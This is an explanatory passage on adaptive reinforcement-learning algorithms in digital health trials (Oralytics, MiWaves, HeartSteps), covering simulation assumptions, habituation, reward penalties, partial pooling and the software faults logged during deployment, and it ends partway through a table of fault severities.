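Research on simulated drug trials shows that these two kinds of accuracy can differ widely. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) collected differences in outcome between treatment and comparison groups from 7,207 trials and trained two copies of the same model to predict them, giving only one copy information about the treatment. On later trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the informed copy had 21% less error than a simple baseline, while the uninformed copy had 30% less. The model had evidently learned about diseases,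 outcome measures and trial designs, and the treatment information made its predictions less accurate. A large language model made better use of this information, with 20% less error when it was given the treatment than when it was not.

The later Oralytics simulators in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) were built on the assumption that a message could never reduce the brushing that immediately followed it. This is plausible, but it meant that no simulated person could skip a session out of annoyance at the message they had just received. The simulated people also began to tire of messages at exactly the thresholds that triggered the reward's penalty for over-prompting, so the finding that a penalty helped was partly built into the simulators.

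Building both the simulated people and the algorithm's prior from the same data causes a similar problem. When the team used ROBAS 2 for both in early simulations, the algorithms hardly needed to learn anything to do well. The team later kept ROBAS 2 for the prior but built the simulated people from a different study, ROBAS 3.

### Varying the assumptions and running a pilot

The usual answer is that a team does not need to know which assumptions are right if the same candidate algorithm performs best under all of them. Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing candidates in a "digital twin", a simulator based on data from earlier deployments. Designers can vary the effect sizes, the differences between people, the amount of drift, and how much data is missing or late. The 2022 comparison by Trella and colleagues covered differences between people and drift, but not missing data, and they acknowledged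 that their four environments might have been too similar to show where the candidates differed.

Varying the assumptions helps only if the variations include something close to the truth. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It describes a way to screen policies on past data and then simulate the promising ones in an environment that matches those data, and it presents the results as a best case.

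A pilot can replace some guesses with evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that the Oralytics pilot, which ran for 35 days in spring 2023, gave the team its first data on how people responded to the prompts. With nine participants and two decision points a day, it produced at most 630 observations. In the resulting prior, the 53-second effect had a standard deviation of 56 seconds. The pilot was also half as long as a participant's time in the main trial, so it provided no data on how people would respond in weeks six to ten. Its participants all started together, whereas people joined the main trial a few at a time.

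Pilots are better than simulations at exposing software faults. In the MiWaves pilot, the algorithm and the rest of the system shared a computer, had memory problems and crashed. A simulation that tested only the learning rule would not have revealed this problem.

After the main trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulator from the usable data of 72 participants and compared pooling with no pooling again. Pooling still did better, but only by 69.7 seconds to 69.4, and the 25th percentiles were practically equal. In the earlier comparison, its advantage had been four to six seconds. The two comparisons are not strictly comparable, because the team had since changed the outcome measure and given the algorithm a more informative prior. Like the earlier simulator, the new one assumed that prompts could not do harm, so it could not test that assumption.

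Even a perfect simulator would leave large uncertainty about the result of a real trial, because that result depends on which people enrol. The standard errors in the 2022 experiment, about 0.6 seconds over 100 simulated trials, imply that average brushing time typically varied by about six seconds from one trial to the next, largely because the simulator drew different people each time. That variation is at least as large as the gap between the best and worst candidate algorithms, and a real trial enrols its participants only once.

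## What goes wrong when behaviour changes over time, partly because of the algorithm?

The Oralytics trial ran from September to July, so its first participants used the app in autumn and its last in late spring. Holidays, a new job or a new phone could have changed how well people brushed, regardless of the algorithm's decisions. Ghosh and colleagues list operating systems, sensors, wearable devices and society among the things that change around a digital health project.

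The algorithm can also change behaviour. Trella and colleagues warn that too many prompts can burden people, lead to habituation (a prompt loses its effect through repetition) and make them drop out. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recommendation can burden a patient even if they ignore it, and that following it can either tire them or build a habit. The paper cites studies in which people used health apps less over time and repeated prompts had less effect.

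The prompts may not have caused this decline, because enthusiasm for a new app may fade anyway. To separate the causes, a team has to compare people who had used the app for the same length of time but by chance received different numbers of prompts.

Dropout also changes the data by changing who remains. Suppose a prompt adds ten seconds of brushing for half the participants and nothing for the rest, and half of those who gain nothing delete the app. The average benefit among the remaining participants rises from 5 seconds to 6.7, although nobody's response to the prompt has changed. This is distribution shift without non-stationarity, and an algorithm learning from the new data would estimate a larger benefit, which favours sending more prompts.

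Gazi and colleagues note that data can also look non-stationary only because the system does not measure part of the state. If Oralytics could measure how tired of prompts somebody was, the data might show that equally tired people always responded alike. It recorded recent prompts as a rough substitute, but not how long the person had been in the trial, so it could not represent a slow decline over ten weeks.

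### How a policy changes its own data

Suppose a Sunday update raises the probability of a prompt from 0.5 to 0.7, or from seven prompts a week to about ten. Some participants start ignoring the prompts, so the estimated benefit falls in the next week's data and the following update lowers the probability. After a week or two with fewer prompts, people respond again and the estimated benefit rises again. A fixed policy can also tire people, but staff can observe how they respond to a constant treatment, whereas in an online system the treatment changes along with the response.

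The formal account of such loops is performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest error on one fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution that results from using that model, and the quantity to minimise is

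PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the error on a data point *Z*, and E means the average. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the people they are tested on.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky-looking borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. To illustrate with their formula for a biased coin, suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted 50%, and each five points of predicted risk above 50% add one point of actual risk. The bank predicts 70% and sees 74% default. It retrains, predicts 74% and sees 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the outcome and further retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

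A stable model may not have the smallest error. In this example, predicting 83% gives a lower average squared error than predicting the stable 75%, even though only 77% of borrowers default when the bank predicts 83%. The higher prediction pushes more borrowers into default, which makes their outcomes more alike and so easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with no flat stretches) and if small changes in the model have only limited effects on people's behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes extensions to more complicated cases, such as when people lose trust after inaccurate predictions. These proofs also depend on assumptions about how people respond.

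The theory only partly fits phone prompts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that the theory's standard version lets deployment change both the outcomes and the model's inputs, and prompts change both. But Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, whenever it is deployed. Habituation breaks that assumption, because the same policy can produce good brushing in week one and irritation in week eight. Their retraining also uses only data from the latest model, whereas each Oralytics update combined data from every policy so far.

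### Why a drift alarm is ambiguous

A drift alarm compares recent data with an earlier baseline and alerts staff when the two differ. In an online system, an update to the algorithm alone can set off the alarm.

Suppose participants brush for 70 seconds without a prompt, an evening prompt adds 10 seconds, and a morning prompt adds nothing. At first the algorithm sends prompts with probability 0.5 at both times. It then correctly learns to use 0.8 in the evening and 0.2 in the morning.

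| Situation | Share of prompts sent in the evening | Benefit of an evening prompt | Average brushing after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 10 seconds | 75 seconds |
| After the update, responses unchanged | 80% | 10 seconds | 78 seconds |
| After the update, people have tired of prompts | 80% | 6.25 seconds | 75 seconds |

An alarm that tracks brushing after prompts could go off in the second situation, where the algorithm is working well and nobody has changed. It would not go off in the third, where evening prompts have lost more than a third of their effect. An alarm that tracks the timing of prompts would go off in both, so staff could not tell from either alarm whether the system was learning or failing.

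A better check compares evenings with and without a prompt. The comparison is fair because the algorithm chooses at random, and with enough data it would show the benefit falling from 10 seconds to 6.25. But the pilot's standard deviation was 62 seconds, so even if the team knew the original benefit exactly, it would need about 6,900 evenings of data before the fall was twice its standard error. The whole trial had only 5,530 evenings, 70 for each of 79 participants.

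Trends in what the algorithm has learned can also mislead. After the trial, Trella and colleagues examined 16 states. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times on the assumption that a prompt in that state had no benefit. For people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, the evidence that evening prompts worked was stronger than chance would explain. For people who brushed almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app, the algorithm really had learned that morning prompts did not help.

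This pattern is consistent with people tiring of prompts, but those states also differ in time of day, brushing and app use. In another state, for poor brushers in the morning, the estimated benefit rose during the trial, but similar rises were common in simulations with no benefit.

### Forgetting old data

The simplest response to change is to give old data less weight. Suppose a prompt's effect is +1 for one person's first 100 prompts, and −0.5 from then on. After *k* more prompts, the average over the whole history is

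(100 − 0.5*k*) / (100 + *k*)

which does not fall to zero until *k* reaches 200. An Oralytics participant had only 140 decision points in all, so an algorithm that learned from that person alone and weighted all data equally would never have discovered the harm.

A sliding window keeps only the latest observations. With a window of 20 prompts, the average effect turns negative after 14 harmful prompts, when the window contains six effects of +1 and fourteen of −0.5. Discounting keeps every observation but gives older ones less weight. If each prompt counts 5% less than the one after it, the average turns negative after 22 harmful prompts.

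Greater speed reduces precision, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. An average of 20 prompts has a standard error √5 (about 2.2) times that of an average of 100. For brushing, suppose one unit of effect is ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 62 seconds around it. The last column gives the chance that the estimate is negative just before the change, while prompts are still helping.

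| Method | Harmful prompts before the average turns negative | Standard error | Chance of wrongly finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All history, 100 prompts | 201 | 6.2 seconds | 5% |
| Discounting by 5% per prompt | 22 | 10.0 seconds | 16% |
| Window of 20 prompts | 14 | 13.9 seconds | 24% |

The first column assumes noise-free data, and the standard errors assume the system already knows how long the person would have brushed without a prompt. In practice, the system must estimate that too, so all three methods would do worse.

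Another option is change-point detection, which looks for an abrupt break and discards the data from before it. This works well when a software release alters the sensor readings on a known day, but less well for habituation, because people may tire gradually and noise can hide small changes.

Pooling data across participants can ease the shortage of data. About five people joined the Oralytics trial every two weeks and stayed for ten weeks, so roughly 25 were enrolled at once, which gives about 350 decision points a week. A window of one or two weeks could therefore have caught a change that affected everybody, such as a holiday. It would have been much less useful against habituation, because it would have mixed people in their first week with people in their tenth. Even in recent data, the newcomers' responses would have hidden the fatigue of people who had been in the trial longer.

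### Continuing to explore

Forgetting old data helps only if new data keep arriving. If an algorithm estimates that prompts do harm and stops sending them, it collects no data that could show that a rest has restored their effect. Oralytics kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, partly so that learning could continue.

At the lower limit of 0.2, someone who found the prompts only annoying would still receive about 28 of them over 140 decision points. But new evidence about that person would accumulate slowly. They would receive fewer than three prompts a week, so filling a 20-prompt window would take about seven of the trial's ten weeks.

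Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, calculated how much a health trial must explore to measure the effects of its actions. The minimum probability of choosing each action rises with the noise and falls with the number of participants, the length of the trial and the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. They also showed that if no action may have a probability above 0.8, the cap adds a total loss of at most 20% of the number of decisions multiplied by the largest possible loss on one decision.

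In a simulation with 15 people and three actions, versions of their algorithms with such limits had more than a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Versions without limits earned more reward but missed that target.

### Modelling fatigue and recovery

Li and colleagues use old data as evidence of how responses change, rather than treating it as out of date, as forgetting does. In their model, each action has its own effectiveness, which may fall when the algorithm uses the action and recover when it does not. After every decision, the algorithm uses the observed result to correct its estimate for the chosen action, then predicts how every action's effectiveness will change by the next decision. It can therefore predict that an unused action will become more effective before trying it again.

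Li and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Thompson sampling and two other algorithms. Ordinary Thompson sampling did worst in a test with 20,000 decisions per run, but the simulated responses followed the same kind of model that the new method assumes. A second test used simulations based on a workplace trial in which, every half-hour, office workers received a message to stand, a message to move or no message. They report that their method produced nearly a minute more standing per half-hour than the next best algorithm, although an earlier algorithm built on the same model performed similarly. Each run in the second test lasted 1,000 decisions, about seven times as many as an Oralytics participant had.

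Pulick and colleagues model the person's overall capacity to engage with treatment instead of the effectiveness of each action. If *x* is today's capacity, tomorrow's is

*x*(next) = *a x* + *b* (if the app recommends something) + *c* (if the person does it) + noise

Here *a* sets how long the past matters, *b* is the effect of being asked and *c* is the effect of taking part. An S-shaped curve converts capacity into the probability of following the next recommendation, so someone with a capacity of zero follows half of them. If *a* = 0.8, *b* = −0.3, *c* = 0.5 and there is no noise, following a recommendation today would raise that person's probability of following tomorrow's to 55%, while ignoring it would lower the probability to 43%. Someone whose capacity had fallen to −1 would follow only 27% of recommendations, but a week without any would raise that to 45%.

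An algorithm with this model can plan to ask less today so that the person will do more later. Pulick and colleagues tested this on simulated patients based on workplace data and found that simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient, but planning helped others considerably. In the worst cases, their algorithm's losses were between a third and a half of those of the next best method.

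These results depend on the app being able to observe a person's capacity every day, for instance through daily questions, with no missing data. People who are tired of an app are the most likely to stop answering its questions, so the missing data would tend to be the data most useful to the model.

### The Oralytics penalty, term by term

According to Pulick and colleagues, recently deployed systems mostly handle change through hand-made features, such as a count of recent treatments, and through adjustments to the reward. Oralytics did both. Trella and colleagues defined the reward as brushing quality minus a cost:

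*R* = *Q* − *C*

*Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

*C* = ξ₁ × [*B̄* > 111 and *Ā* > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [*Ā* > 0.8] if the algorithm sends a prompt, and 0 if it does not

*B* is the number of seconds spent brushing and *P* the number spent pressing too hard. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. *B̄* is the person's average brushing quality over the previous 14 decision points, and *Ā* is the share of them with a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decision points, with the latest counting for about 11% and the oldest for 4%. The threshold of 111 seconds was the median brushing time in an earlier study, after the team had cut longer sessions to 120 seconds.

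The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ set the size of the penalty. Trella and colleagues planned to set both to 100 but left room to revise them. Suppose someone who usually brushes well has received prompts on 60% of recent occasions. After another prompt, this person brushes for 125 seconds, five of them too hard. The quality score is 120, but the first part of the penalty applies and subtracts 100, so the reward is 20. Without the prompt, a quality score of 110 would have given a reward of 110. The algorithm therefore learns to withhold prompts in this situation, even though the prompt improved brushing by ten seconds. If the share of occasions with prompts rises above 80%, both parts apply and the penalty is 200, more than the highest possible quality score.

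An algorithm that planned ahead would send a prompt only if the immediate gain exceeded the loss of future reward, meaning the future reward expected without the prompt minus that expected with it. Trella and colleagues call their cost term a "crude proxy" for this loss, which a bandit ignores. The proxy is even cruder in practice, because the cost jumps at fixed thresholds while the algorithm's linear model can only learn a gradual slope. Some of the cost therefore spreads to people just below the thresholds.

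The team tested weights from 0 to 180 on simulated people. Anyone who passed the thresholds lost 20%, 50% or all of their response to prompts, depending on the simulation. A week later they recovered fully if prompting had eased, and otherwise lost the same proportion again. Having no penalty gave the worst results at all three levels of fatigue, both on average and for the people who brushed least. The best penalties were heavier when fatigue was stronger. In the mildest case, average brushing was best without the extra penalty for good brushers.

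The right penalty depends on how quickly people tire of prompts, and the team had to choose it from studies in which nobody had received a prompt. Each Sunday during the trial, the algorithm could revise its estimate of a prompt's benefit, but not the thresholds or the weights. If people who brushed poorly began to tire at 40% instead of 80%, no penalty would apply until long after the harm had begun. If they did not tire at all, the penalty would make the algorithm withhold prompts that still worked.

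## What goes wrong when people respond differently to the same action?

Because Oralytics used full pooling, two people in the same state had the same chance of receiving a prompt, even if prompts helped one and annoyed the other. Trella and colleagues expected people to differ in this way but still thought pooling would work better.

### When the average hides a minority

Suppose a prompt improves the outcome by 1 for 70% of people and worsens it by 1 for the other 30%. The average effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so a shared policy learns to prompt everyone. More data will not change this, because +0.4 is the correct average.

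The table shows the average effect per decision point if the system starts by prompting on half of all occasions and learns to prompt on 80%.

| Group | Prompts on 50% of occasions | Prompts on 80% of occasions |
|---|---|---|
| People whom prompts help | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| People whom prompts harm | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Everyone | +0.2 | +0.32 |

Staff who watched only the average would see it improve and miss that three in ten people were doing worse. A fixed model can also harm a minority, but here the harm grows as the system learns. If the policy could tell the two groups apart, and prompted the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the average would be +0.5.

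A shared policy can sometimes distinguish between people who respond differently to the same action. If prompts annoy mainly people who rarely open the app, Oralytics could learn this, because app use is part of the state. But according to *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (2025), people with similar recorded features may need different actions, and relying too much on incomplete information can cause long-term losses. Age, for example, is only a rough guide to somebody's metabolism. A questionnaire at enrolment may not solve the problem either. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) expect such information to explain only part of the difference between people's activity patterns.

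### When one person's data are too few

Giving each person a separate policy avoids the averaging problem but leaves very little data for each policy. If a prompt really adds ten seconds to an Oralytics participant's brushing, and the algorithm sends prompts on half of all occasions, the estimated benefit after two weeks has a standard error of about 23 seconds, given unexplained variation of 62 seconds. The estimate then has a one-in-three chance of being negative, which would suggest that prompts do harm. After all 140 decision points, the standard error is still about 10.5 seconds and the chance of a negative estimate is about one in six. Sending extra prompts to collect more data could instead reduce the data collected, because anyone who deleted the app in annoyance would supply no more.

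### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a person's own data with everybody else's. In the simplest case, the estimate for one person is

*w* × (the person's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the group average)

with the weight

*w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*² / *n*)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the true effects across people, *s* is the standard deviation of the noise in one observation, and *n* is the number of observations of the person. If everyone responds identically, *t* is zero and the person's own average gets no weight, which is full pooling. *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (2025) uses a similar measure of spread for many users from one population.

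Suppose *t* = 1, which is close to the spread in the 70/30 example, and *s* = 3. The table is for someone whose own average is −1 in a group that averages +0.4.

| Observations of this person | Weight on own data | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.26 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 81 | 0.9 | −0.86 |

Partial pooling starts each person's estimate near the group average and moves it towards their own average as evidence accumulates. Because a person's own average is noisy, learning separately for each person would, after nine observations, get the direction of the effect wrong for 16% of people, whether prompts help or harm them. Partial pooling lowers the overall error rate to 14%. The rate falls to 8% for people whom prompts help but rises to 27% for the minority whom prompts harm, because the group average pulls their estimates upwards.

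The weight given to a participant's own brushing data would grow slowly. If the true benefit of a prompt varied between people with a standard deviation of ten seconds, that weight would still be just under a half at the end of the Oralytics trial.

### The MiWaves algorithm

MiWaves, the trial on cannabis use, had even less data per person, with two decision points a day for 30 days. In *reBandit*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) ruled out learning separately for each person for this reason and designed an algorithm with partial pooling.

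The algorithm, also called reBandit, uses a mixed-effects model, which splits each weight into two parts:

weight for one person = population weight + individual adjustment

The population weight is the same for everybody. The individual adjustments, known as random effects, follow a bell curve centred on zero, whose width corresponds to *t*. During the trial, the algorithm estimates this width and the amount of noise by searching for the values that make the recorded rewards most probable. If participants differ more than expected, the estimated width grows and each person's own data count for more.

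The reward was a score from 0 to 3 for engagement with the app. The state had three yes-or-no features: recent engagement, time of day and recent cannabis use. As in Oralytics, the probability of sending a message stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm also subtracted a penalty for each message, in proportion to how much that person's scores varied.

Ghosh and colleagues set the starting spread for each weight at 0.1, so that the algorithm would treat people as similar unless the data showed otherwise. They estimated the noise at 0.95. With these values, the simple formula gives a person's own data a weight of only 0.4 after all 60 decision points. The algorithm therefore begins close to full pooling, and how far it personalises depends on whether it detects a larger spread soon enough.

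To test reBandit, they built simulated users based on 42 people in an earlier study and ran 500 simulated trials, each with 120 users, in each of 15 environments. They compared it with a fully pooled algorithm and with sending messages at random half the time. The table gives the average total score per user, out of a possible 180, in four of those environments.

| Environment | reBandit | Full pooling | Random |
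|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal effect of messages, no habituation | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
| Low effect, no habituation | 129.4 | 129.1 | 129.0 |
| High effect, no habituation | 132.3 | 132.2 | 131.1 |
| Minimal effect, strong habituation in everyone | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |

Partial pooling helped most where messages had little effect on average, though even there it added less than one point. Full pooling did no better than chance in that environment. The advantage of partial pooling almost vanished when Ghosh and colleagues made the effects stronger, but they explain that their method also made the simulated users more alike. Real people might differ more when messages have stronger effects, so the simulations may understate the value of personalising. They did not include an algorithm that learned from each person separately.

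### How pooling spreads problems between people

Pooling lets the first recruits influence the treatment of people who join months later. Oralytics began acting on its updates after the fifteenth participant had started. In a population where prompts harm 30% of people, they have a one-in-twenty chance of harming at least eight of the first fifteen. The average effect in that group would be negative, and a shared policy would start withholding prompts from newcomers, most of whom would benefit from them. Later data could correct the mistake, but more slowly because the algorithm would be sending fewer prompts.

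Early recruits may also differ systematically from later ones. In HeartSteps, a series of trials of an app that encourages physical activity, participants in Seattle walked most between noon and 3 p.m., according to Xu and colleagues. In a later trial in Southern California, which began after the start of the pandemic, walking peaked twice, from 6 to 9 a.m. and from 3 to 6 p.m. Step counts do not show how people respond to the app's suggestions, but a policy that had learned the best times in Seattle could easily have chosen poor ones in California.

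One person's faulty data can also affect everyone. Suppose a prompt adds five seconds of brushing for each of 15 participants, but a software fault loses one person's data after every prompt and records zero seconds. If that person normally brushes for 100 seconds, the prompt appears to reduce their brushing by 100 seconds, and the average effect falls from +5 to −2 seconds. With 79 participants, the same fault would lower the average only to +3.7 seconds, so errors matter most early in a trial, when there are fewer participants.

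Oralytics kept malformed data out of its updates, but a format check would accept an erroneous zero, since people sometimes skip brushing. Trella and colleagues describe several faults in Oralytics and MiWaves, though none in which one person's bad data altered the policy for everyone else. Pooling also makes participants' data statistically dependent, which complicates later analysis. With individual policies, the risk is that the software matches someone to the wrong one. In MiWaves, an error in the list of active participants caused one person to receive an option meant for another.

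### Did HeartSteps really personalise?

HeartSteps learned from each person separately, so it is a good study in which to look for personalisation. Its algorithm decided five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion to a participant's phone. Over 90 days, each person had up to 450 decision points, about three times as many as in Oralytics. The reward was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale.

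In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 91 participants. For the first week, participants only wore a fitness tracker. In the second week, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 while the algorithm learned from the results. From then on, the algorithm chose the probability, between 0.2 and 0.8, and updated its estimates every night. It used Thompson sampling, started from a prior based on a pilot study, and allowed for the burden of recent messages.

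As in Oralytics, patterns that look like clear evidence of learning can arise by chance, because the algorithm's random choices determine which data it collects. The estimates for some people in the trial showed such patterns. For one participant, the estimated benefit of a suggestion stayed above zero after the first few days. Each night's estimate includes all the earlier data, so a chance run of good results in the second week can keep the estimate positive for a long time even if suggestions do nothing.

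Ghosh and colleagues tested for this with simulated reruns of the trial, a method that the Oralytics team later adopted:

1. They calculated the share of days on which each person's estimated benefit was positive, and flagged anyone with a share of at least 90% or at most 10%.
2. They fitted a model of each person's step counts and set the effect of suggestions to zero.
3. They ran the algorithm on this model 500 times for each person, with new random choices each time but the same recorded circumstances and unexplained variation in steps.
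4. They compared the real results with those from the reruns, in which any apparent benefit had to be due to chance.

Of the 63 people with enough usable data, 18 were flagged. About 20% of the reruns flagged at least as many, so the total of 18 is weak evidence of personalisation. The result was clearer when helpful and unhelpful effects were counted separately. Suggestions appeared to help almost every day for 17 people, more than in any of the 500 reruns, and appeared unhelpful almost every day for only one person, fewer than in any rerun. Taken individually, 13 of the 18 had patterns that chance rarely produced in their own reruns, while the patterns of the other five could easily have arisen by chance.

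These results are better evidence that the algorithm learned than that people responded differently to suggestions. The reruns were set up as if suggestions helped nobody, so the 17 people would also stand out if suggestions helped everyone equally. In that case, a shared policy might have worked just as well for them.

A further test checked whether the algorithm had learned to treat the same person differently in different circumstances. One feature recorded whether the person's activity at that time of day had recently been more variable than usual, and it appeared to matter for 39 of 60 people. Being away from home and work appeared to matter for seven of 12. Both counts were higher than in any rerun. The designers had also expected recent use of the app to matter, but it appeared to for only four of 43 people, and chance could explain all four.

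The method can rule out luck in the algorithm's choices, but not every other explanation. It assumes that the algorithm's linear model of step counts is correct and that people's responses stay the same over time. The reruns also differed slightly from the real trial, in which some data arrived late and the software had to fill the gaps.

### Why a subgroup audit is not enough

Auditors can compare a fixed model's results for men and women, or for younger and older patients, once before release, but each update to an online system can change how its policy treats any of these groups. Partial pooling also gives each participant a separate policy, so MiWaves could have produced up to 3,600 policies with daily updates for 120 participants over 30 days.

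Auditors could test the learning rule on simulated groups in advance, or repeat the comparison during the trial. However, the resampling method fits its models to each person's whole record, so its results come too late to help the people in that trial. A simpler check during the trial would compare brushing with and without prompts in one group, but this would also take time. Suppose prompts shortened brushing by ten seconds for 30% of Oralytics participants, and auditors knew who those participants were. With about 25 people enrolled at once and prompts on half of all occasions, the estimated harm would take about six weeks to reach twice its standard error. By then the policy would have changed about six times, and many people in the group would have finished the trial.

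## What breaks in a live system that keeps rewriting its policy, and how is it caught?

Detecting that prompts are harming some participants can take weeks of data, but a software fault can change what everyone receives overnight. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams built monitoring systems to catch such faults during their trials, and later published accounts of what went wrong.

### Algorithm fidelity

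Clinical trials have long had staff who check implementation fidelity, or how closely the treatment people receive matches its design. Independent boards review participants' safety, and auditors compare the trial's database with the original records. Trella and colleagues argue that a trial with an online algorithm needs additional monitoring because the algorithm keeps revising the rules that determine who receives which treatment.

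This monitoring should protect what Trella and colleagues call algorithm fidelity, which they define as an online RL algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and preserve the scientific usefulness of the data. In practice, the people who build and run the algorithm are responsible for both.

Safeguarding participants means not sending so many prompts that they become a burden, or so few that participants lose the benefit. The software should also not drain a phone's battery or fill its storage. Preserving the data means ensuring researchers can find out after the trial whether prompts improved brushing, and for whom.

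The term covers only faults that the algorithm causes or directly controls, such as failing to save the state behind a decision, and excludes others, such as a crash of the phone app. Trella and colleagues use "system fidelity" to mean how well all the components work together, and "participant fidelity" to mean whether people do their part, such as keeping their phones charged. Several of the incidents below began outside the algorithm, but a participant who receives no prompts is affected in the same way whichever component failed.

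### The MiWaves trial

MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants recruited across the United States through social media. All used cannabis at least three times a week and had some motivation to cut down. For 30 days, the app asked each participant to complete a check-in every morning and evening about matters such as sleep and cannabis use. As soon as the participant finished or the time for the check-in ran out, the algorithm decided whether to send a message. That made 60 decision points per person and 7,320 in all.

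The reward measured engagement with the app, which the team assumed would lead to less cannabis use. A person scored 0 for ignoring the app, 1 for browsing it for more than ten seconds without checking in, and 2 for completing the check-in, or 3 if they also reported having thought about or used an idea from the messages (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

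The MiWaves algorithm updated its policy every day at 4 a.m. Eastern time. On Sundays at that hour, it also re-estimated the noise in the data and how much people differed from one another, which together determine how much it pools data across people. MiWaves collected all its data through its own app, whereas Oralytics relied on an outside company for its brushing data. The MiWaves app did not store a schedule of future messages, so the system had to produce each decision when it was needed.

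### What went wrong in Oralytics

Seven technical faults affected Oralytics's RL service, the software that contains the learning algorithm. Trella and colleagues list when each fault occurred and how many people it affected.

| Date | Fault | Participants affected | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | The service could not read its own database | 1 | Prompts went out at random, with probability 0.5 |
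| 16–17 November 2023 | The service was down | 23 | Phones used the schedules they had saved |
| 17 November 2023 | The service could not read its own database | 1 | Prompts went out at random, with probability 0.5 |
| 25–30 November 2023 | Data on app use did not arrive | 1 | Updates left out the affected data |
| 15–16 December 2023 | Data on app use did not arrive | 1 | Updates left out the affected data |
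| 24–25 January 2024 | The service was down | 24 | Phones used the schedules they had saved |
| 21 February 2024 | The service could not read its own database | 5 | Prompts went out at random, with probability 0.5 |

The problems affected 109 participant-days, counting each person once per day, or about 2% of the 5,530 in the trial. The two outages account for 94 of the 109 and probably affected nearly everybody enrolled at the time. Developers ended both outages by restarting the system.

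Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, explain the causes they could find, but they had not found the cause of the database failures when they published. After each failure, they restarted the database and watched it for a week.

The missing data in November resulted from the trial's growth. The main controller, which supplies the RL service with data, accepted only a limited number of requests per minute. As more people joined, the service exceeded the limit and received an empty reply for one participant. It could not process the reply, so it automatically emailed the developers, who worked with the controller's developers to make the requests more efficient. The pilot was much smaller than the main trial, so it could easily have missed a fault that depended on the number of participants.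 The gap in December occurred because the controller supplied one participant's data in a form that the service could not process.

Staff discovered another fault themselves early in the trial, when their dashboard showed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The RL service had created the schedules correctly, but the controller had not waited long enough to collect them all and sent blank schedules to some phones. The controller's developers fixed the fault on the next business day, and the RL team recorded which participants and decision points it had affected. The saved schedules probably didn't help, because they were meant for phones that failed to fetch a new schedule, and these phones had fetched a blank one.

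A storage fault caused the largest loss of research data. Because of an engineering problem, the system incorrectly saved the data of seven of the 79 participants, and Trella and colleagues had to exclude all seven from their analysis.

### What went wrong in MiWaves

An online trial that recruits through social media can attract false sign-ups. The MiWaves team screened applicants with tests to exclude bots, checks for duplicate internet addresses, and identity checks such as selfies, but staff still had to remove some fraudulent participants on the first day. Nobody updated the RL algorithm's list of active participants to match, so one person received the treatment decision meant for another. Within a day, developers added a check that kept the list up to date and restarted the algorithm.

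Twice during the trial, the computer shared by the algorithm and the controller also ran so low on memory that the controller malfunctioned and the algorithm and its database crashed. Trella and colleagues describe a crash during a daily update. The software had not yet marked the update as successful, so after restarting it went back to the previous policy and completed the update the following day.

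The team added memory and set up an automatic email to warn them when memory use passed a threshold. The warning came once more during the trial, and they added memory again. Ghosh and colleagues recommend running each component in its own container, a software package with its own share of the computer's resources, so that one component cannot use up another's memory.

A less visible fault occurred when a participant travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in. The controller skipped its tasks for that decision point and sent the algorithm empty or duplicate data. This affected fewer than 3% of decision points, so the team did not fix it during the trial and had the algorithm exclude the data.

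But the empty replies also stopped the algorithm from updating its record of whether it was morning or evening for that participant, so the later values were wrong too. Developers fixed this within two business days by having the controller include the time of day in each message to the algorithm. This was probably the time-of-day bug that the team released a new version of the code to fix during the trial.

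### Red, yellow and green

Trella and colleagues recommend that a team list possible faults before a trial and sort them by severity, so that staff know what to deal with first.

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | The fault harms participants' experience or the usefulness of the data | Somebody receives an unreasonable number of prompts | Fix it immediately |
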